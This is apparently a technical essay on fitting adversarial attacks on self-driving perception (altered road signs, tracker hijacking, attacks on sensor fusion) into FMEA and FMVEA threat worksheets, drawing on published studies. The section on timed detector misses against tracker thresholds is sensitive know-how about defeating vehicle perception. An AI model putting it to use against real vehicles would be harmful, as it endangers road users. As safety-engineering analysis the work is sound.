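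Spoofing is no easier to apply, because FMVEA reserves it for connected devices and a sign has no connection to the car. One could stretch the definition to cover a complete counterfeit sign, since whoever puts it up is posing as the road authority, but the case is weaker for tape on a genuine sign. Elevation of privilege also fits in a way, because the attacker sets a speed limit for the car, which only the road authority is supposed to do. If the alteration hid the sign from the classifier, the result would resemble denial of service.

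Marques and colleagues accept that one threat can belong to several STRIDE categories, so this overlap is not itself an error. But the label matters because it guides the team's choice of countermeasure. If a team labels the threat "tampering", it will look for ways to protect data integrity, such as digitally signing each picture. A picture of the altered sign is genuine, so it would carry a valid signature. The label "spoofing" would lead the team to look for ways to authenticate the sender, and the camera would pass that check too.

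The 2014 paper does describe a similar attack, although it isn't a STRIDE entry. Schmittner and colleagues give the exploitation of an injection flaw as an example of an elaborate threat mode. The attacker needs access to the system's input and must send an exactly formulated signal. An altered sign also reaches the software through a permitted input, and its content exploits a weakness in how the software reads it. A programmer can usually repair an injection flaw by making the software reject the dangerous input, but this is harder for a classifier because nobody can specify in advance which pictures are dangerous.

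For this reason, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements the company's existing threat-modelling practice with threats specific to machine learning. A related Microsoft list has a separate entry for adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because someone has shone light of a certain colour on it. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack wrote that he would not expect a STRIDE analysis to find attacks of this type unless the analysts had special training. A team that uses FMVEA for perception could therefore add "altered input" to its checklist as a seventh threat mode, which would be more reliable than hoping that someone interprets "tampering" broadly enough.

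### A row for the road

A seventh threat mode for altered signs still has to be assigned to a row. In the illustration it would go in the classifier's row, although the attacker never touches the classifier. Alternatively, the analyst could treat the road scene as an input channel and give that channel its own row.

A 2018 paper offers a basis for this. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, argue that earlier descriptions of attackers concentrated on networks or on the vehicle and so missed someone who targets a road sign without interacting with the car. They divide perception into four stages:

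| Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Phenotype | The observable traits of a road object, such as its size, colour, behaviour and any marks people have made on it |
| Acquisition | The signal's path from the object to the vehicle, and the detection and classification that follow |
| Processing | Tracking, and matching data from different sources |
| Storage | Stored tracks, maps and algorithms |

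The tape acts at the phenotype stage, and the wrong answer appears at the acquisition stage. Monteuuis and colleagues call an attacker who alters signs to fool sensors a "Ground Truth Falsifier", and classify this attacker as an outsider, malicious, local, active and indirect. "Indirect" means the attacker reaches the real target, the vehicle, through something else.

With this model, the worksheet gains a fifth row:

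| Component | Vulnerability | Threat mode | Component effect | Vehicle-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scene (speed limit sign) | Anyone who can get to the sign can alter it | Altered input | The sign no longer looks like a 35 to the classifier | Car speeds up towards 85 in a 35 zone |

The classifier's row then keeps its vulnerability and lists the altered sign as the cause, and the team can remove the question mark. The attack now takes up two rows, one for where the attacker acts and one for the weakness that lets the attack work. The team has to link them, because neither row describes the attack on its own.

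Monteuuis and colleagues also consider people who alter signs for fun. They class these attackers as direct because the sign is the target, but a car may still misread it. In FMVEA terms, a vandal with no interest in cars is closer to a random failure cause than to a threat agent, and a team could estimate how often vandalism happens from a road authority's repair records. The road scene may therefore need one row for vandalism and another for attacks, with the same effects but different ratings.

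Monteuuis and colleagues suggest protecting the "phenotype integrity" of signs with measures such as anti-graffiti coatings, but a carmaker cannot coat every sign its cars will pass. When the team assigns the new row's countermeasure to a responsible person, that person works for a road authority and has probably never seen the worksheet.

For the vehicle itself, they propose mechanisms to assess how far it should trust what it perceives. A plausibility check compares a reading with other sources or with the highway code, and a consistency check looks for sudden changes over time. Only the plausibility check is likely to help against the taped sign, which gives the same wrong reading in every picture. In their comparison of security models, STRIDE covers the integrity of road objects but not the trustworthiness of perceived data. The judgement about road objects is generous, given how most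 versions of STRIDE define tampering. The one about perceived data matters more to a carmaker, because its engineers can influence how far the vehicle trusts a reading.

The researchers attribute these gaps to STRIDE's origins in ordinary computing. A second 2018 paper with the same first author, *SarA* (Monteuuis, Boudguiga and colleagues), found a similar gap in the car industry's methods, which did not support "confusion" threats.

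A row for the whole road scene would be too broad to be useful, since it would include every sign, lane marking, vehicle and pedestrian. A team could divide it using the examples in the attacker model, in which someone forges a road marking, changes a real sign or removes one. These cases match Molloy and McDermid's prompts "commission", "incorrect" and "omission", so the team could apply those three prompts to each type of road object.

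Even then, some attacks on the scene involve no error. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who fakes a collision to block the car or extort money. The camera and classifier detect a real person in the road, and the planner correctly brakes. The road scene row can include this attack, but no countermeasure in the perception pipeline would help.

The attacker model is a classification and was not tested on a vehicle. The paper acknowledges that researchers had not yet demonstrated some of the attacks on tracking and fusion. Attacks using altered road signs were better established, and the paper cites experiments with them.

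### Is a road sign a public network?

The choice of row also affects the attack probability score. The attacker in the illustration is the opportunistic hacker from the test stand example, and the camera and its software are commercially available, like the parts in that example. Only reachability is uncertain, because the 2014 paper defines it in terms of networks.

| Rating | Sign counts as "no network" | Sign counts as a public channel |
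|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1 | 1 |
| Capabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Reachability | 1 | 3 |
| Unusualness | 2 | 2 |
| Attack probability score | 6 | 8 |

The 2014 paper supports the higher score, although a literal reading of the definition gives the lower one because the sign and the car share no network. Schmittner and colleagues rated the test stand's mobile phone link as public because it was wireless and therefore open to anyone. Anyone can also send light from a road sign to the camera, without a password or radio equipment.

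A difference of two points matters because FMVEA scores tend to lie close together. Suppose the same hacker could also interfere with the car's internal wiring, which counts as a private network and has a reachability of 2. That attack requires someone to get into the car and scores 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. The altered sign ranks below it if the sign counts as "no network", and above it, which is more sensible, if the sign counts as a public channel. With a catastrophic severity counted as 4, the sign's risk number would be 4 × 6 = 24 in the first case and 4 × 8 = 32 in the second.

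Cybersecurity analyses under ISO/SAE 21434 can run into the same difficulty. Marques and colleagues describe two ways to rate how feasible an attack is. The first gives a higher rating the more remote the attacker can be. This is ambiguous for the altered sign, because the person with the tape must stand next to it but may be in another country when the car drives past. The second rates the effort an attack takes, using factors such as time, prior knowledge and equipment. It suits the sign better because it doesn't depend on a network or a distance.

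FMVEA rates the attacker's capabilities but not the effort an attack requires, so an attack can score lower after it becomes easier. Working out an alteration that fools a classifier may take an expert, but once someone has published it, others may be able to copy it. The attack is then easier and probably more likely, but a copycat with low capabilities gets a 1 where the expert gets a 3, so the copycat's score is two points lower.

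The score also does not reflect how many cars are affected. An intruder in one car's wiring affects that car, while an altered sign can affect every passing car that uses the same classifier. A team could allow for this in the severity column, as Chemali does with a factor for the share of systems affected.

Finally, the team has to decide where to enter the score. Repeating the 8 in all five rows would make one attack look like five, but entering it only in the road scene's row would leave the classifier's row without a score, even though that is where the carmaker can do most. A practical solution is to enter the score once, in the road scene's row, and have the other rows refer to it.

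### One item for the whole perception module

Pavlitska and colleagues avoid most of these decisions by treating the whole perception module as one item in their joint HARA and TARA. The module receives camera images and sends the planner either a list of detected objects or a map that labels each part of the image. Reading traffic signs is one of its tasks.

For the TARA, they define six assets that need protection. They set aside the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model, because weaknesses of neural networks do not affect these directly. The other three assets are the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the perception outputs. Each of them has one row for a lack of robustness, the weakness that adversarial inputs exploit:

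| Asset | Threat | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data integrity | A crafted object in the scene adds malicious noise to the sensor data | Medium (physical access) | High | Robust training, detection |
| Network behaviour | Manipulated images in the training data teach the network to misbehave | High (easy to inject) | High | Monitoring of the data set |
| Perception outputs | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium (physical proximity) | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

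Adversarial training means training the network on deliberately altered inputs along with the correct answers.

An altered speed limit sign could go in the first row or the last, so the analysis clearly covers it. The HARA covers it even more explicitly, with a safety goal that calls for robustness against manipulation "in sensor inputs or the environment". This wording includes the roadside, which most definitions of tampering leave out.

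The security goal for the sensor data is less suitable, because it is to prevent anyone from injecting or modifying these data, and the crafted object does neither. A carmaker could meet this goal completely, with protected cables and digitally signed images, and the sign would still fool the network. Describing the object as "noise" in the data hides the difference between altering the data and altering the sign.

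Pavlitska and colleagues state that the ratings are their own judgement. They did not use incident records, consult a larger group of experts or run an experiment. Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, they consider it easier to get manipulated images into the training data than to put a sticker on a vehicle. That may be true if a developer collects pictures from public sources, but footage from a carmaker's own test drives is harder to reach than a parked car. All three rows also end up with a high risk, so the ratings do not help a team decide which threat to tackle first.

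Using one large item lets a team begin before anyone has settled the architecture, and it gives the safety and security engineers the same boundary to work with. The analysis would also remain valid after a redesign in which one network replaces several components, because it does not depend on what is inside the module. The team also does not have to decide whether the tape is an attack on the sign, the camera or the classifier.

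The team loses guidance on which part to change when it uses one table for the whole module. The component rows in the worked example suggest that a better camera would not help, that the tracker will repeat the classifier's error, and that the planner could check the limit against a map. The table for the whole module doesn't show the first two points because it treats the components as a single item, and it doesn't show the third because the planner is outside that item. Most of the treatments it lists are ways to improve the network, which is useful but leaves out the rest of the vehicle. Pavlitska and colleagues did not set out to trace in full how failures spread. A team could reasonably start with their large item to make sure the attack is recorded, then use component rows to choose the countermeasures.

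### Three classifiers and a vote

If the classifier is the part to change, one option is to have several classifiers vote. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) combines three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and uses an FMEA to weight their votes.

Their worksheet treats traffic sign recognition as one item with eight failure modes. The first is an ordinary misclassification, the fifth is a cybersecurity breach, and the sixth is a misclassification caused by an input designed to deceive the software. The researchers thus gave this attack its own row, separate from hacking, without needing a STRIDE label. But they calculate a risk only for the ordinary misclassification.

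For that row, they rate every possible confusion between two signs. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign is level 0, because it poses no danger. Level 1 covers minor effects, and level 2 covers errors that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80. The levels count as 0, 1 and 10 points. Each classifier's risk score is its average number of points per test picture:

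risk score = (10 × serious errors + 1 × minor errors) / number of pictures

AlexNet, for example, made 45 serious and 155 minor errors on 6,315 pictures of German traffic signs, so its risk score is 605 / 6,315, or about 0.096. The weight of a classifier's vote is inversely proportional to its risk score. The usual detection rating is left out because the system has to work in real time.

In the method that worked best, each classifier divides 100 percent among the possible signs, and the system multiplies these percentages by the classifier's weight and adds up the results for each sign. Gao and colleagues calculated weights of 0.13 for AlexNet, 0.30 for VGG16 and 0.57 for EfficientNetB0. Suppose that an altered 30 sign fools AlexNet and VGG16, which both give 80 percent to "80" and 20 percent to "30", while EfficientNetB0 gives 90 percent to "30" and 10 percent to "80". The total for "30"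 is then about 0.60, and the system reads the sign correctly even though two of its three classifiers are wrong. If only EfficientNetB0 is fooled, and each classifier's percentages for "30" and "80" are swapped, the total for "80" is about 0.60 and the system misreads the sign, so the classifier with the largest weight is the obvious target for an attacker.

The weights depend on choices that have little to do with the classifiers. Gao and colleagues split their test pictures in half, calculated the weights on one half and counted errors on the other. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying their formula to the second half, first with their own scale and then with serious errors counting as 2 points instead of 10.

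| Classifier | Serious errors, second half | Minor errors, second half | Published weight | Weight from second half | Weight if a serious error counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45 | 155 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| VGG16 | 20 | 62 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 17 | 27 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight in two of the three cases. This matters most in a simpler form of weighted voting, where each classifier names only one sign, because a classifier with more than half the weight wins every vote, whatever the other two choose. Whether a classifier gets that much weight can depend on which pictures the team used and how many points it gave to a serious error.

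On unaltered pictures, the full method did slightly better than the best single classifier, with 11 serious errors against 17. Gao and colleagues also tested two standard attacks that make small changes to digital pictures. The one-step attack hardly affected the vote, which still read about 98 percent of the signs correctly. The stronger, ten-step attack reduced this to about 62 percent. Serious errors rose from 14 to 48, far fewer than the 539 that AlexNet made alone. The FMEA probably helped limit serious errors, because a simple majority vote had nearly the same accuracy but made 338 of them. The paper's phrase "exceptional robustness" is still hard to justify, since the system misread almost four signs in ten under the stronger attack.

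The attacks may also have been easier to resist than they appear. EfficientNetB0 seems to have had more than half of the weight in the simpler weighted vote, since the two had identical results on unaltered pictures. They should then have had identical results under attack as well, but the vote classified 61 percent of the signs correctly and EfficientNetB0 alone only 55 percent. Unless the weights had changed, the two tests must have used different altered pictures. Those in the voting test may have been designed to fool a single classifier and not the combined vote, which a well-informed attacker would target.

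The weights come from errors on unaltered pictures, but the classifier that makes the fewest dangerous errors on those pictures may not be the hardest to attack. On unaltered pictures from a second collection of signs, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 each made no serious errors and 19 minor ones. Under the ten-step attack at its lower strength, EfficientNetB0 made 40 serious errors and VGG16 made 26. To weight the votes for an attack, the team would need to calculate a risk for the sixth row of the worksheet as well as the first.

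Gao and colleagues changed the pictures after a camera took them, so their attacks are tampering in the strict sense of the 2014 paper. They did not test an altered sign on a road, where the same tape has to cause misclassification from different distances and in changing light.

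## Object tracking: when detector errors and vehicle behaviour diverge

Gao and colleagues counted misread signs image by image, but a vehicle rarely acts on a single image. A tracker between the detector and the planner determines which detections are used. It filters out many of the detector's errors before they reach the planner, but it can also prolong an error from a tenth of a second to two seconds. A failure table that lists only detector errors can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

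### How a tracker links one picture to the next

The tracker keeps a record of each object's position and speed, called a track. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. A Kalman filter, a standard method for making estimates from noisy measurements, predicts where each object will be in the next image. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the newly detected ones, usually by their overlap (IoU), and chooses the best overall pairing. It then moves each track towards its matched box and updates the speed. The higher engineers set the expected detection noise, the closer the track stays to the filter's prediction.

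The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and it deletes a track that has had no match for R frames. A common recommendation is to set H to the number of frames in 0.2 seconds and R to the number in two seconds, which gives H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera that records 30 frames per second. With these settings, a false detection that lasts for three frames never becomes a track, and a tracked car that the detector misses for a second stays in the description of the scene.

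Small position errors have a different effect, because the tracker uses the misplaced boxes to correct its estimate. Suppose a stationary car has a box 40 pixels wide, centred on pixel 100. The tracker accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. It then moves its position estimate halfway towards the matched box and adds half of the gap to its speed estimate. The detector places the box too far to the right in the first two pictures and correctly in the third. These numbers are illustrative.

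| Picture | Predicted centre | Reported centre | Corrected centre | Speed (pixels per picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 115 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 (correct) | No match | 10 |

In the third picture, the predicted and real boxes share 15 pixels of a total width of 65, so the IoU is only about 0.23. The tracker treats the real car as a new object, while the old track keeps moving right with no car in it. Two slightly misplaced boxes do more damage here than two missing ones, because if the detector had missed the car completely in the first two pictures, the prediction would have stayed at 100 and matched the real box in the third.

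### A track that leaves its car

Jia and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit this correction step, in an attack they call tracker hijacking. They sampled 100 video clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos, and picked 20 by hand. They tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road in ten clips and a moving car appear to leave the road in the other ten. To do this, they digitally altered a small area on the back of each car, then ran a detector, YOLOv3, and a tracker on the altered images.

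The attack counted as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any track once the attack had stopped. On average, it needed two to three consecutive frames. Attacking three frames succeeded in nearly 100 percent of cases, and attacking one succeeded in 30 or 50 percent, depending on the noise setting. An attack that only made the detector miss the car succeeded in at most about 25 percent of cases unless it lasted for all R frames. This second attack sometimes worked because the vehicle carrying the camera changed direction during the gap, so the car reappeared away from its predicted position.

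Jia and colleagues estimate that an attack which only hides an object needs a success rate above 98 percent when R is 60, because 59 misses out of 60 would not delete the track. This estimate is, if anything, too low, because if misses are independent, an attack that succeeds in 59 of 60 frames on average has only about a 36 percent chance of producing 60 misses in a row.

After a hijacking, the tracker keeps the empty track for up to R frames and leaves the real car untracked for H frames. With the recommended settings, the phantom lasts up to two seconds and the real car is missing for 0.2 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, the vehicle travels about 27 metres in two seconds and less than 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. Jia and colleagues warn of emergency stops and crashes, and the phantom seems the greater danger because two seconds is long enough for the vehicle to brake hard unnecessarily. But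 their experiment ended at the tracker's output and included no planner or moving vehicle, so it supports a failure-table entry for the effect on the tracker, but any entry for the effect on the vehicle is still a guess.

How well hijacking works also depends on the type of tracker. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested it on newer, learned trackers, using videos of dense crowds instead of traffic. Hijacking lowered the score for keeping each object's identity over time from 75.9 to 51.6 for a tracker called MOTR, but only from 83.3 to 79.0 for one called Samba. However, an attack aimed at this newer type of tracker cut Samba's detection score from 47.8 to 12.4. A team that replaces its tracker would therefore have to repeat the analysis, even if the detector stays the same.

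### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on stop signs over a car's whole approach to the stop line. They printed altered signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a simulated car whose detector found the sign at the measured rates. Its tracker used a Kalman filter, its planner came from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and its speed control came from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system.

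The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates of 5.2 to 71.2 percent at the detector, averaging about 45 percent. At 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, none of them made the car run a stop sign in any setting where it reliably stopped for an untouched sign. The tracker always confirmed the sign while the car still had room to stop. At 30 miles per hour, the car must start braking at least about 15 metres before the stop line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4 percent of pictures under one of the attacks.

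*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* gives this result as a central reason for testing attacks on complete, moving hardware. But the highest figure, 71.2 percent, owes a lot to how the researchers counted. It belongs to an older detector, YOLO v2, which found the signs this often:

| Distance | Untouched sign found | Altered sign found |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
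| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The average gives equal weight to all nine ranges, four of which are combined in the last row of the table. In five ranges, the attack has a success rate of practically 100 percent, but the detector couldn't find the untouched sign there either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the untouched one. Much of the gap between detector errors and vehicle behaviour therefore disappears when only the failures caused by the attack are counted. The evidence that the system absorbs detector errors is better with YOLO v5. Between 25 and 30 metres, the attack cut its detection rate from 89.4 to 48.4 percent, and the car still stopped.

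Wang and colleagues then revised the attacks to suit the distances at which a real car sees the sign and must decide to brake. For YOLO v2 at 25 miles per hour, the results changed as follows:

| Version of the attack | Success at all distances | Success where it matters for braking | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| First revision | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
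| Second revision | 78.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Both revisions | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

The first revision raised the overall success rate by only three percentage points, but the car went from stopping every time to driving past the sign in nine out of ten runs. An engineer rating the detector by its average error would hardly have noticed the difference.

The protection was also weaker for pedestrians. Without any of the revisions, an earlier attack that hides a person with a printed T-shirt led to collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs. With YOLO v5, the collision rate was 0 at 25 miles per hour, 10 percent at 30 and 60 percent at 35. A faster car has to start braking farther from the person, where the detector is more likely to miss them.

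The simulator removed detections at random, which probably makes the tracker look better than it is. Even at a 60 percent miss rate, the misses were scattered, with hits in between. In a real approach, misses are likely to cluster, which makes the tracker more likely to drop a track or never start one.

### What four commercial cars remembered

In the later study of four commercial cars, Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software, and 28 of 30 attack combinations had no effect. They drove at 5 miles per hour on the top deck of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and ran each test three times. A hiding attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign but after passing a speed limit sign. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, identified only as C2, in all three runs, but neither hid a speed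 limit sign from it.

To test whether the cars retained a sign after it was gone, the researchers displayed one to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

The researchers name this memory as one possible major reason for the low success rate, but their results suggest that it can't be the only one. C1, the car without a memory, resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, while C2, which has a memory, was the only car that any attack fooled. The detectors in the other cars may have recognized the altered signs, since the attacks were designed on different software. These explanations are different cases in a failure table. If the detector read the sign correctly, there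 was no component effect. If it missed the sign for a while and the memory covered the gap, there was a component effect that did not reach the driver, and the car's safety depends on that memory.

The low speed also matters because it gives the car more chances to memorize the sign, and a hiding attack has to succeed every time. If memorizing a sign takes one second and the sign is visible from 30 metres, a car has about 13 chances at 5 miles per hour and about two at 35. An attack that works 80 percent of the time on each chance would then succeed in about 5 percent of slow approaches and 65 percent of fast ones. The parking structure's speed limit kept the test safe, but it may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

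*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an older, more alarming result, in which altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The two results are compatible, because a vulnerability in one system is only weak evidence that others are vulnerable.

### Tests of whole vehicles since 2025

More recent studies confirm that an attack's success against a model can differ from its success against a vehicle, but they only partly explain why. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore printed patterns that could make a car's software detect a stop sign. In several tests the model output "stop sign" far more often than "pedestrian", yet the vehicle did not stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work. The tracker may never have confirmed the sign, or the planner may have treated it as irrelevant.

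*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains more clearly why false stop signs succeed. In simulation, the researchers measured how often a car stopped for a sign that should not have affected it. The attacks differed mainly in how far away the car first recognized the false sign, and recognizing it from farther away gave the car more time to react. Distance therefore affects the outcome for planted signs as well as hidden ones.

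Tests on recorded images cannot show this kind of effect, because the next image is the same whether or not the software would have braked. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied attacks to recorded driving videos and measured how far OpenPilot's model misjudged the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres, against 0.30 metres for random noise. That error is large enough to matter, but the test could not show how it would change the car's driving.

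On the road, each action a vehicle takes changes what its camera records next. *AD²* (2026) points out that errors can cascade through this loop and that researchers have rarely studied attacks in it. The paper tests models that learn the whole driving task. These models may have no separate tracker, in which case an engineer has no threshold to enter in a worksheet.

*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) calls for evaluation at the level of tracks because attacks can split one track into several or create false ones. This is a useful intermediate step, since a developer can measure tracks without building a complete car. It still would not measure braking distance, which decided the outcome in the 2023 simulation. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing and a bias towards short evaluations among the main gaps in the field.

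### Five misses in a row

Suppose a tracker drops an object after five consecutive misses, and the detector misses the object in 10 percent of frames, independently from frame to frame. The probability that it misses the object in any given five consecutive frames is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. A two-second approach to a stop sign, at 30 frames per second, contains 56 such sequences, so the probability of losing the track at some point is about 0.0005, or one approach in 2,000. If the tracker does lose the sign, it usually finds it again within a few frames.

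An attacker who can choose which pictures the detector misses needs only those five. If the detector finds the sign in the other 55, its miss rate for the approach is 8.3 percent, lower than the 10 percent without an attacker. The table compares these two cases with two other patterns, for a tracker that needs four consecutive detections to create a track.

| Pattern of misses | Pictures missed | If the sign already has a track | If the sign has no track yet |
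|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | Lost in about 1 approach in 2,000 | Track usually starts within a few pictures |
| Five in a row, at a chosen moment | 8.3% | Lost | Track starts late or is soon lost |
| Four misses, one detection, repeated | 80% | Kept | Track never starts |
| Three detections, one miss, repeated | 25% | Kept | Track never starts |

An occurrence rating based on average error would rank these patterns in the wrong order. The detector that misses 80 percent of frames never loses an existing track, while the one that misses 8.3 percent does. For a sign without a track, a detector that finds it in three frames out of four is as useless as one that finds it in one out of five.

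An attacker may not need to choose the individual camera frames in which the detector fails, which few can do on a real road. A piece of tape stays on the sign all the time, but the effect of an altered sign varies with distance, so the misses tend to come in one block. The revised attacks of 2023 worked because that block covered the distances that mattered. Other attacks allow some timing. According to *Dynamic Deception*, the pedestrians can end the attack at any moment by moving apart, or keep pace with the car so that the pattern stays in view for longer. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a more robust detector, also considers patterns projected onto a sign, which an attacker can switch on and off.

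The figure of 0.00001 is also too optimistic for ordinary faults. If one miss makes the next one 80 percent likely, because of low sun or a dirty lens, a given run of five has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04, which is roughly 4,000 times higher with the same average error. A team can correct this by recording how long runs of misses last on its test drives, which makes the occurrence rating for accidental failures meaningful. The attack still needs its own row and rating, as in FMVEA.

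### A row for consecutive misses

A defender of the component table could reply that the team only has to add the row "object missed for N consecutive pictures" to the detector's part of the worksheet. The row describes a component's output, so it belongs in an FMEA, and the team can rate faults and attacks separately. If the team knows that the tracker drops an object after five misses, it can enter N = 5 and test for it. For that vehicle, the row solves the problem in the example.

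However, nothing in the detector determines N. Wang and colleagues collected the following settings for their 2023 simulation:

| Source of the setting | Detections needed to create a track (H) | Misses needed to delete it (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 |
| Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system | 3 | 5 |
| A research paper | 4 | 40 |

If a detector missed an object for ten consecutive frames, the first two systems would lose the track and the third would keep it. A supplier that sells the same detector to three carmakers would therefore have to ask each of them before filling in the effect column. For cars with a sign memory, no number of frames is the right limit, because the memory ends at a place, not after a set time.

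Whether the car runs a stop sign also depends on how hard the planner brakes the car. In simulations of an unrevised attack on YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour, the car never ran the sign when it could brake at 6.0 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4, it ran the sign in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with Autoware's. With only ten runs per setting, the difference between the trackers may be chance. The effect of braking is easier to explain. Gentler braking takes about 1.8 times the distance, so the car has to confirm the sign from farther away, where this attack is stronger. The sign and the detector were the same in all of these runs, so the detector's row would have needed several entries for its vehicle-level effect.

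The team can deal with this by making N a reference instead of a fixed number. The detector's row would read "missed for long enough that the tracker drops the object or never creates it", and point to the tracker's current thresholds and the planner's braking distance at each speed. VDA's procedure already includes mapping the interfaces between components, so the team could record these values there. Anyone who changes a threshold would then have to reopen the detector's row, even though the detector itself has not changed. Someone also has to realize that the sequence matters, which is easier when the team starts from a missed stop and works backwards.

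Hijacking needs another row, because the detector reports a box in every picture and the count of consecutive misses stays at zero. *AdROD* counts an attack as successful if the detector misses an object, labels it wrongly or places its box badly, so a team could use those three cases as prompts. The team might word the new row as "box displaced in the same direction for two or three pictures". The countermeasure for hijacking can conflict with the one in the first row. If the team raises R from 5 to 60 so that a few misses no longer delete a stop sign, an empty track at 30 pictures per second can last two seconds instead of a sixth of a second, which gives the car much more time to brake for a vehicle that isn't there.

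## Camera and LiDAR fusion: attacks that reach several components

A second sensor is the obvious protection against a tracker that follows an empty box. If the camera's detections make a parked car appear to drift into the road, a LiDAR can measure where the car really is. Sensor fusion catches many such errors, but how well it works depends on which sensor is wrong and whether an attacker has made the error match the other sensor's data.

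### How a second sensor changes the severity column

Early fusion merges the data before any detector runs, so unlike late fusion, it produces no separate camera and LiDAR results to compare. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a third arrangement, in which one sensor guides the other. For example, the camera finds a car, and a second network then searches the LiDAR points in that direction for the car's exact position.

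A component table for such a vehicle might contain these two rows, with illustrative ratings:

| Component | Failure mode | Vehicle-level effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Misses a pedestrian | None, because the LiDAR detects her | 3 |
| LiDAR detector | Misses a pedestrian | None, because the camera detects her | 3 |

Each row is reasonable on its own, because an FMEA examines one cause at a time and assumes that everything else works. But each row relies on the other detector working, and no row covers the case in which both miss her, which would have a severity of 10.

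The low ratings also depend on the fusion rule. Suppose each detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians and reports a phantom in 1 percent of empty scenes, independently of the other detector.

| Fusion rule | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 1% |
| Report an object if either detector finds it | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Report an object only if both find it | 1.99% | 0.01% |

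The team can justify a low severity for a missed pedestrian only under the first fusion rule, and for a phantom only under the second. Real fusion software weighs the evidence in more complicated ways, but the same trade-off applies. A row that contains "the other sensor will catch it" is therefore incomplete unless it also includes the type of error and the fusion rule.

### Faults that fusion absorbs

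Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how well fusion tolerates ordinary faults. They used FMEA to list 16 types of camera fault and eight types of LiDAR fault, then injected them into Baidu's Apollo, which uses late fusion, in a driving simulator. They ran each of 100 traffic scenarios with and without a fault and counted a safety violation only if the fault-free run had none. Violations included collisions, running a red light, blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination. The table shows the average number of violations for three faults that can affect either sensor.

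| Fault | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor knocked to a different angle | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

The two severity ratings of 3 clearly should differ. Apollo tolerated a misaligned camera because the LiDAR still supplied correct positions, but the camera could not correct the distances from a misaligned LiDAR. Even the mildest LiDAR fault caused 51 violations, while the worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused 34.2.

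For each scenario, a search algorithm looked for the most harmful version of the fault, so these figures show how often it found a dangerous version and are not accident rates. The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They succeeded in about 60 percent of the selected camera-fault cases and 80 percent of the selected LiDAR-fault cases.

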